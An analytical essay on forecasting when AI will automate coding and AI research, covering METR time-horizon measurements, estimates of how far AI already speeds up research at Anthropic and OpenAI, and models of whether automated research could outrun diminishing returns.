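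Growth sped up. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached about half that, and in March Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because few of its tasks were still too hard for the models.

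METR's update of 20 November added harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, that others are more open-ended, and that models did worse where the work called for judgment. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

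A doubling time is meaningful only when all the models have attempted comparable tasks. The 27 hours and February's 12 hours come from different sets of tasks, and the 12 hours was a very rough estimate, so the doubling time of nearly eight months that they suggest is unreliable.

### How uncertain the horizons are

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, as Cotra pointed out, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a note that March, METR (2026) examined where the uncertainty came from and concluded that the biggest source was the choice of tasks. With so few long ones, a handful can move the result a great deal. METR had published some of its tasks, for example, and when it left those out, the model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from a few optimisation tasks that Opus 4.6 happened to do very well. (Anthropic said it had not trained on them.)

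Easy tasks can distort the estimate too. METR's curve predicts that a model with a long horizon will almost never fail a very short task. Models occasionally do, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved the model's results. The 80% horizon almost doubled.

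The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are probably the ones whose length METR has overestimated most, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. METR's correction for this lowered those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

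The growth rate is better established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't test one possible exception. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, it has underestimated the length of those tasks in particular, which could change the doubling time.

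All these checks cover only METR's kind of task, which is self-contained, clearly specified and easy for a program to score. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models from their general benchmark scores, then compared them with horizons on real work, using data the companies have published about their internal AI use. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

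The table shows how many months each of these errors would move a forecast date, at 3.6 months per doubling.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the horizon | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy task lengths, by METR's rough correction | 30% lower | 2 months |
| Leaving out the public tasks (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 3 months |
| A systematic error in the human times | 2.3 times higher or lower | 4 months |
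| Bottom to top of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 | 12 times | 13 months |
| Benchmark tasks compared with real work at OpenAI | 33 times | 18 months |

Because horizons grow exponentially, even a gap as large as Naam's delays the forecast by only a year and a half if it stays constant. Naam thinks it is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. Four months is a short period, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But if horizons on real work do grow more slowly, forecasters who extend the benchmark trend are using the wrong growth rate, and a fixed correction won't make up for it.

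### How long is long enough?

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate was that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours. Lifland's was 125 working years. When a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked why their forecasts differed, Lifland answered by putting his own values into Kokotajlo's version of the model, one after another.

| Parameters | Automated Coder |
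|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | June 2028 |
| The same, with a present doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| The same again, with a requirement of 125 years instead of 1 | December 2029 |
| Lifland's medians | November 2029 |

The two changes account for the whole gap between the model's dates, and most of it comes from the required horizon. The forecasters' final dates were somewhat further apart, at mid-2028 and mid-2030. Lifland thought the biggest difference outside the model was Kokotajlo's intuition that progress in coding agents was leading to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028.

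Estimates of the required task length that differ by a factor of 125 are about seven doublings apart. At 3.6 months each, seven doublings take 25 months. At the 4.5 months that Lifland used, they would take 31, but changing the required length by this factor moved the model's date by only 14 months. The last seven doublings take about two months each in the model because it assumes that doublings become easier and that AI will by then be speeding up research. The required length therefore makes less difference to the forecasts of people who expect acceleration.

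Neither length is close to what METR has tested. Nobody can time a person on a task of 125 working years, because that is longer than anyone's career. Even one-year tasks would be very slow and expensive to time, and METR would need dozens of them. Kokotajlo's estimate had been three years until that spring. The AI Futures Project said in its April update that he cut it to one because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". It's reasonable to lower the requirement after seeing a model with a 12-hour time horizon do more than expected, but how much to lower it is a judgment call, and the update lists no similar change by Lifland.

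One reason Lifland gives for the disagreement is that Kokotajlo thinks an Automated Coder doesn't need to be as reliable. If the coder must succeed at tasks of a certain length 95% of the time instead of 80%, and its success curve has the same slope as Opus 4.6's, the 80% horizon has to be about 13 times as long. That is nearly four of the seven doublings. How much failure a company can tolerate is largely a factual question. It depends on how quickly someone notices a mistake and how much it costs to fix, and companies that already delegate coding to AI could study both.

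The forecasters also differ over how to count work that many people do in parallel. If 50 engineers spend two and a half years on a system, that could count as one task of 125 years, 50 tasks of two and a half years, or thousands of tasks of a few days. METR counts work as short if people can split it up without talking to each other, but a big software project is only partly like that. Researchers could investigate how far engineers can divide such a project, but the length assigned to the part they can't divide is a convention. Two forecasters who choose different conventions will state different requirements even if they expect the same AI to be good enough.

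Kokotajlo also makes an argument about escape velocity, which Lifland admits he doesn't fully understand. As Lifland describes it, the AI needs only a horizon long enough that it improves faster than the tasks in front of it get longer, so it doesn't have to handle the longest tasks at the outset. Whether that will happen is a factual question about future growth. But the argument also changes the meaning of the requirement, from being able to finish a project today to being able to finish it by the time the AI reaches the hard part.

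So a good part of the factor of 125 may come from definitions, and the milestone itself is imprecisely defined. It depends on a company's choice between laying off its human software engineers and giving up AI for their work, and another reader objected that no company actually faces that choice. A company that did either would fall behind its competitors, unless AI was already so far past the threshold that the engineers hardly mattered. The definition also doesn't specify a point in the wide range between a company that layoffs would ruin and one that has already let its engineers go because they weren't worth their pay. One of the forecasters agreed that these were weaknesses but said that every alternative they had considered seemed worse.

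Someone else suggested using the point at which a company's spending on AI reaches some fraction of its payroll. Anyone with access to the accounts could check that. But spending also depends on prices, so a company might hand nearly all its coding to AI and still spend very little on it.

### Does each doubling get easier?

In the AI Futures Model, the doubling difficulty growth factor is the growth in effective compute needed to double the time horizon, divided by the growth needed for the previous doubling. At a factor of 1, every doubling is equally hard, and the horizon grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. Below 1, each doubling is easier than the last, and growth is "superexponential", or faster than exponential. Above 1, growth gradually slows.

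If effective compute grows steadily, we can work out the consequences by hand. Let the next doubling take T months and each later one d times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

$$T \times \frac{1 - d^{\,n}}{1 - d}$$

months, or simply nT when d is 1. Suppose the 80% horizon is one hour today and the next doubling takes four months. One working year is then 11 doublings away and 125 working years are 18 away.

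| Each doubling takes | Time to 1 working year | Time to 125 working years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 27 months | 34 months | 7 months |
| 6% less | 33 months | 45 months | 12 months |
| the same time | 44 months | 72 months | 28 months |
| 6% more | 60 months | 124 months | 64 months |

A factor that differs from 1 by only a few per cent moves the date by years, because the effect compounds at every doubling. The factor also determines how much the required horizon matters. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's requirements are met only seven months apart in the top row, but more than five years apart in the bottom row. The 14 months in Lifland's comparison are closest to the result for a 6% reduction, although in the full model some of the acceleration comes from AI doing research.

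With d below 1, the horizon becomes infinite in a finite time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, that happens after 40 months. This result is central to the argument for superexponential growth. A good engineer who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one without learning much more. An AI that matched such engineers at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. So anyone who expects AI to catch up with engineers at every length has to expect growth to become faster than exponential at some point.

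The causes of the trend so far give this some support. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons partly to AIs becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. An AI that catches most of its own mistakes can keep working where an earlier one would have gone off course, so the length of the task matters less and less.

But the argument doesn't establish when the trend would bend. That might happen at a horizon of a week or a century, and the trend could slow first. Long projects require abilities that short ones hardly test, such as learning how an organisation works or dealing with the consequences of last year's design. Companies would also struggle to train AI on long projects, because each attempt takes so long and success is hard to score.

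Both stories are plausible, and the model's date depends heavily on which one a forecaster believes. Kwa says this parameter can move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. He therefore left the time horizon out of METR's simplified model, and expected even rough estimates of uplift to narrow a forecast more than the time horizon would.

### Why did growth speed up?

The doubling time has clearly fallen. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is about 110 days. Doublings may be getting easier, but the fall could also be due to a change in how companies train models or to AI speeding up the research.

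Automated AI research can't have started the speed-up in 2024 because, as Kwa notes, AI automated very little research before 2025. It may well matter by now. In November Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress there by a factor of about 1.7. A forecaster who mistakes such a speed-up for easier doublings will count it twice, once in the shape of the trend and again in the part of the model where AI does research. Until August the AI Futures Model's forecasts were too early because of a related error, the assumption that progress was as fast as human researchers alone would have made it.

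The effect of new training methods is harder to separate from the effect of doublings becoming easier. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability accelerated at about the time companies introduced reasoning models in 2024. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' compute.

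If task length grows tenfold a year, it doubles every 3.6 months, the same as METR's figure for November. By that comparison, the slowdown hasn't come, but growth hasn't accelerated further either. Growth has picked up a little compared with the estimates from April, when Kokotajlo put the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland, who allowed more for a return to the older trend, put it at 4.5. The estimates aren't precise enough to distinguish a steady trend from a gently accelerating one.

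Older data help less than they seem to. METR compared an exponential with a hyperbola for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. In a simple hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the comparison is evidence against a d of 0.5 but is very little help in judging 0.94. A steady 6% reduction with each doubling would have cut the doubling time almost in half over ten doublings, roughly matching the total fall since 2019. It fits the timing of that fall less well, because it predicts a drop from 185 days in 2024 to about 160 in 2025, while Greenblatt found 135. A sudden drop looks more like the effect of a new training method, but with only a handful of leading models a year, it could also be noise.

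Another problem is that equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard for AI. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI, they found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023 and the best models reached about an hour in early 2025, so some of the growth in those years took less improvement in ability. Growth since then has been fast on a harder part of the scale, which suggests that AI's underlying ability has accelerated more than the horizon shows. The estimates also suggest that difficulty doesn't rise steadily with each doubling of task length, and nobody knows how it changes around 1,000 hours.

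Another year of data won't settle it either. Starting from 27 hours, a constant doubling time of 3.6 months gives a horizon of about 340 hours by December 2027. If each doubling takes 6% less time than the last, the horizon will be about 430 hours. To distinguish the two, METR would need many tasks that take people several months, and confidence intervals that span far less than a factor of 12. Yet over 18 doublings, the same 6% shortens the total time by more than two years.

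A company could test this more directly by training several models with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute, then measuring how much extra compute each doubling of task length takes. This would separate the effect of compute from the effects of new training methods and AI research. Without such a test, forecasters have to estimate how fast effective compute has grown from benchmark results that improved over the same period. Faster benchmark progress can then mean that algorithms are improving faster or that each doubling takes less effective compute, and forecasters can't tell from the data how much each contributes.

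### Moving away from the horizon

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had decided that the method had "huge weaknesses". Lifland and colleagues said they didn't know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be. They kept the horizon as one of three ways to set the requirement, alongside company revenue and coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. They were less uncertain about how much uplift an Automated Coder would need, and expected the exact shape of the uplift trend to matter less. The horizon's main remaining advantage was being easier to measure. When they revised their forecasts again in November, none of the simple extrapolations they listed used the horizon.

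## How much does AI already speed up AI research?

Recent estimates of present uplift range from 1.04x to 12x, even though AI companies use AI in their research every day. That daily use should make uplift measurable, unlike the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs.

Part of that range comes from measuring different things. A programmer might write code four times as fast with AI but do the whole job, including meetings and deciding what to build, only twice as fast. Doubling every researcher's speed doesn't double the rate at which algorithms improve, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Even if algorithms did improve twice as fast, models wouldn't, because part of their progress comes from bigger training runs. So a company's programmers could write code four times as fast while its overall progress speeds up by only 20%.

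### Randomised trials

The cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up developers is to decide at random, task by task, whether they may use it. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The follow-up trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. These are uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04. Both confidence intervals included slowdowns of up to 9%.

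METR thinks the AI of late 2025 probably sped developers up, and by more than the trial showed. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. According to Dubach, 30% to 50% of the participants said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason, and METR was also paying less than before.

Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI cuts five of them to 50 minutes each and the other five to 15 minutes each. The true uplift is 1.85, but if the developer keeps the second five out of the trial, the measured uplift is 1.2. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because developers have more tasks they would hate to do by hand.

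METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several AI agents at once. If three agents each take an hour to do a task, the developer finishes three tasks in that hour, but a trial that times each task separately may find no gain. METR called the method unreliable and began looking at alternatives, such as using software to analyse coding agents' transcripts. The trials are still decent evidence that uplift on open-source work was modest in early 2025, but they are little help in estimating uplift at AI companies in late 2026, which have better models and do different work.

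### Asking the staff

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, and they produce much higher numbers. In November 2025, Anthropic surveyed heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 among its staff. They reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, according to a forum post by wunan, who didn't believe it. For Opus 4.6, released in February, the median was still 2x and the mean was 2.5x, and for Claude Mythos Preview the geometric mean was 4x, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* By October, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

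There are good reasons to doubt these answers. METR's first trial found that developers judged their own speed-up badly and tended to overestimate it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey in it was weak evidence, citing the small sample, the coarse answer options, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

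The question is also ambiguous. AI might write a tool in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, which is 40 times as fast, but nobody may have been willing to spend a week on it because it was worth only half a day's work. METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed and the value of the work in its own survey that spring. Such questions are closer to what a timeline model needs, but METR warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

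The growth in the survey answers may be more reliable than their level. The AI Futures Project reports that coding uplift in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The excess over 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, or 3.6 doublings, about one every two months. This doubling time is still right if staff always overstate the excess threefold, but it is too short if they exaggerate more as they grow fond of their tools. The surveys also asked different groups about different models, and the two medians of 2 alone would suggest no growth over the winter.

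### Counting code and experiments

Companies can also count what their researchers produce. Anthropic reported in its essay *When AI builds itself* that a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It added that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the figure measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In July, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate what the eightfold increase in code implied for research as a whole. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone give researchers an uplift above 2 in every economic model Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree with these assumptions, which affect the size of the estimate. For example, if coding and all other research work combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.4 for coding, eight times as much code raises output by a factor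 of 2.3. If half the lines are padding, the factor is 1.7.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to speed up less than either, since research has many other bottlenecks and people still chose the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), lists lines of code and numbers of experiments as "outputs", along with a score for the capabilities of OpenAI's models. A forecaster should instead treat the code and experiment counts as inputs. If AI makes experiments easier to run, researchers will also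 run less promising ones, so twice as many experiments may yield far less than twice as many discoveries.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far measures how fast the models improve. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 on what became the *Independent Assessment*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic also shared training metrics and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment apart from free use of Claude. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data.

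Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 this number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR said most of them fit the data about equally well.

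Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The newer unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

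AI's share of this speed-up is harder to estimate. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thought other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, an estimate it called substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the total speed-up is a factor of 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, the same value that Lifland and colleagues inferred from the assessment.

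*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". Outsiders can't assess the bottleneck finding because Anthropic removed the details.

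Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible and also suggests that the evidence was good. METR couldn't describe, among other things, its estimates of algorithmic progress, which are what a forecaster would most like to have. A sceptic who thinks the true factor is 1.3 therefore has only METR's judgment and a benchmark trend that is compatible with 1.3.

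Nobody at Anthropic seems to have a precise answer either. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

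### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026) estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

At the rates Kwa assumed, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, with training compute contributing a factor of 2.6 and algorithms a factor of 5. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would go through two years of growth in one, increasing 169-fold. Training compute would still contribute a factor of only 2.6, so algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 65, which would take 2.6 years at the old rate. Algorithms would therefore be improving 2.6 times as fast as before, which is within Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3.

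This step is arithmetic once we know the two growth rates, but nobody knows the rate for algorithms very well. If algorithms used to improve 1.7-fold a year, the low end of the estimates in the studies *GATE* cites, they must now be improving 3.8 times as fast.

Next, Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, so each has an exponent of about 0.5. If only labour changes, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress takes 2², or 4, times the labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. (Cotra lowers the bottom of the range from 2.5 to 2 here, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.)

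Finally, ideas get harder to find, and Anthropic has been using them up faster than usual for months, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did. Cotra guesses that the uplift to labour is now about 10x.

| Step | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | about 2 | Benchmark scores, plus evidence that Anthropic redacted |
| Algorithmic progress | 2.5 to 3 | Arithmetic, given uncertain growth rates |
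| Research labour at the start of the speed-up | 4 to 9 | An assumed Cobb-Douglas function with equal exponents |
| Research labour today | perhaps 10 | A guess about how much harder ideas have become |

Only the top row is a measurement. The third row depends heavily on the exponent for labour.

| Exponent for labour | Labour needed for algorithms to improve 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
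| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.35 | 7.2 times | 23 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 243 times |

Kwa's model uses exponents from about 0.1 to 0.35, so it would require more labour than Cotra's calculation, and an implausible amount in most of that range. People at Anthropic would presumably have noticed a 243-fold increase in their productivity. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or AI has helped in a way the formula omits, or AI has sped up progress by less than a factor of 2.

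The result also depends on which models the top row includes. METR's estimate with all developers was 1.4. If AI again accounts for 80% of the excess over 1, it speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.32 and algorithmic progress by 1.5. With Cotra's exponent, the uplift to labour is then 2.3. The same calculation with Anthropic's models alone gives 4.6, twice as much. Both figures are before any adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

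Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 from the Slack polls. I wouldn't put much weight on this match, since a slightly different exponent would have given 5 or 25, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Under Cotra's definition, a tenfold uplift is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. That is a bigger speedup than ten times the staff would give, and Anthropic probably couldn't have matched it by hiring any number of people. Someone who voted for "12 times faster" in a Slack poll may not have had this definition in mind.

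The calculation also works in reverse. Before the assessment, Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive. With Cotra's exponent, algorithms would improve 1.3 times as fast and overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast. That fits the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz, but METR's central estimate is far above that range.

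### Three numbers and a date

The AI Futures Project's simple uplift model can turn these estimates into dates. If uplift is U today, an Automated Coder needs an uplift of A, and the excess doubles every T months, the wait in months is

$$T \times \log_2 \frac{A - 1}{U - 1}$$

Only present uplift varies in the table. The requirement (A = 20) and the doubling time (T = 5) stay at Kokotajlo's medians, and counting starts from the time each estimate describes.

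| Estimate | Period | Uplift | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, new recruits | late 2025 | 1.04 | 44 months | mid-2029 |
| METR's trial, returning developers | late 2025 | 1.2 | 33 months | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | April 2026 | 4 | 13 months | May 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's median | August 2026 | 2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | October 2026 | 12 | 4 months | February 2027 |
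| Cotra's inference | November 2026 | 10 | 5 months | April 2027 |

Cotra's estimate covers research labour as a whole, and coding uplift is probably higher. The figure for the returning developers and Kokotajlo's median lead to almost the same date, because an uplift of 1.2 in late 2025 would have grown to about 1.7 by August. The early dates are hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI can't yet do the most important parts of model training on its own, which suggests that the numbers from Anthropic's staff are too high for this formula.

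The doubling time is uncertain too. The surveys implied 2 months, but Mythos Preview was unusually good for its release date, and correcting for that gave 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. If October's polls are treated as a continuation of April's survey, the excess rose from 3 to 11 in six months, doubling every 3.2 months. Slack polls are weak evidence, though, and the people who vote in them may be the keenest users.

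The required excess of 20 is still a judgment. The full AI Futures Model gives 32, which the forecasters lowered because the model ignores that AI can also do coding tasks in ways less efficient than a person's. Each doubling of the required excess adds five months, slightly more than a doubling of the required time horizon does at present rates. The required excess matters less than the required horizon only because the values under discussion differ by a factor of 1.6, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland's required horizons differed by a factor of 125.

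So the dispute has largely shifted from a definition to the measurement of present uplift. This is progress, because a company could run a better study next month. But the measurement still depends partly on a definition. Two people who agree on everything that happens at Anthropic can report different uplifts if one counts tools that nobody would have built by hand and the other doesn't.

### Measuring the inputs to Kwa's model

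Kwa's eight-parameter model needs similar measurements, but it follows the share of research tasks that AI has automated instead of extending a trend in uplift. It consists of two equations:

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{a} C^{\,b}\, S^{\,1-\beta}$$

$$f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log CS - \log E)\big)$$

S is algorithmic efficiency, S′ is how fast it improves, L is human labour, C is compute, and a and b are the exponents from the Cobb-Douglas function. The higher β is, the faster ideas get harder to find. The second equation gives f, the share of tasks automated, as an S-shaped function σ of effective compute, CS. AI automates half the tasks when effective compute reaches E, and v sets how steep the curve is.

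Kwa assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, which implies an uplift between 1.33 and 2. Going from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, or 7 to 20 months if effective compute grows 13-fold a year.

METR's note on the model proposes several ways to narrow these ranges. To estimate the share automated today, researchers could run more trials, ask staff at AI companies, or collect transcripts of real work with coding agents. One AI judge would decide from each transcript whether the agent had succeeded. Another, calibrated on tasks with known times, would estimate how long the task would have taken a person. Using transcripts avoids asking developers to work without AI, though someone still has to check the judges.

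To measure the steepness of the curve, researchers could repeat the same uplift study over several years, list what gets automated each year, or give older models the tasks that people now give to newer ones. Testing older models would be quickest, but it would probably exaggerate the steepness because people choose those tasks knowing that the newer models can do them.

Kwa wanted to test the model on data from before 2026, but didn't think it was feasible. AI automated very little research before 2025, so f was close to zero and 1/(1 − f) was close to 1. The model would therefore have given nearly the same output for those years whether automation was about to increase quickly or slowly. A good fit to past data would have supported the model's assumptions about labour, compute and ideas, but provided almost no evidence about the feedback loop that drives the forecast.

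The evidence from Anthropic allows a first rough check. In Kwa's model, an uplift of 10 means that AI has automated 90% of research tasks. Suppose Anthropic was at 50% in January, the top of Kwa's range. Reaching 90% by October would take at least 27 times as much effective compute, and more than 500 times as much if the steepness is in the middle of its range. Effective compute would grow 7-fold in nine months if it grew 13-fold a year, and 47-fold if it grew 13-fold every six months. Cotra's estimate is therefore possible in Kwa's model only if automation proceeds at close to the fastest pace Kwa thought plausible. An uplift of 4.6, calculated above from Anthropic's models before adjusting for harder ideas, fits more easily because it could require only a sevenfold increase.

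## Would automated research outrun diminishing returns?

If AI did all AI research, the feedback loop might make progress faster and faster, or progress might jump and then gradually slow because new ideas get harder to find. In many models, the outcome depends on one parameter, the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once.

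### Why the threshold is 1

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}\,E^{\lambda}$$

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate each other's work it is lower. The exponent β, as in Kwa's model, sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

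$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{E^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

With a fixed staff, every doubling of A cuts the growth rate by a factor of 2^β. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E equals kA for some constant k. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

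The growth rate now rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce, but keeping up the pace then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort. If r is 1.5, the company needs 1.6 times the effort and has twice as much, so progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, it needs 2.7 times the effort, so progress slows down.

Even with r below 1, automation could matter a great deal. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's AI. Suppose such a workforce immediately made software progress five times as fast, r was 0.7, and β was 1. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months today, progress would slow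 to its old pace after about 16 months. By then, software efficiency would have improved more than 200-fold, which would have taken nearly three years at the old pace.

### Estimates of r

If software improves at a steady rate, E^λ/A^β must be constant, so β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E. The ratio r = λ/β therefore equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and researchers can estimate it without knowing λ and β separately.

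The best data come from Stockfish, the chess program that also supplied a parameter for *GATE*. Its developers test every proposed change and record how much each accepted change improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts those gains into equivalent computing time, uses the number of tests as the measure of effort, and estimates r at 0.83. The standard error is 0.15, so a true value of 1 would be unsurprising. Estimates of r for the whole US economy are only about 0.3.

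Other kinds of software have no such record. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three fields of AI. They counted the papers published in each field and compared the growth in papers with a published estimate of how fast the field's software had improved. They started from broad priors for the exponents and updated them on these data. Chan and colleagues cite the resulting 90% intervals to support the claim that fully automated research could accelerate.

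| Field | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.07 to 3.21 |

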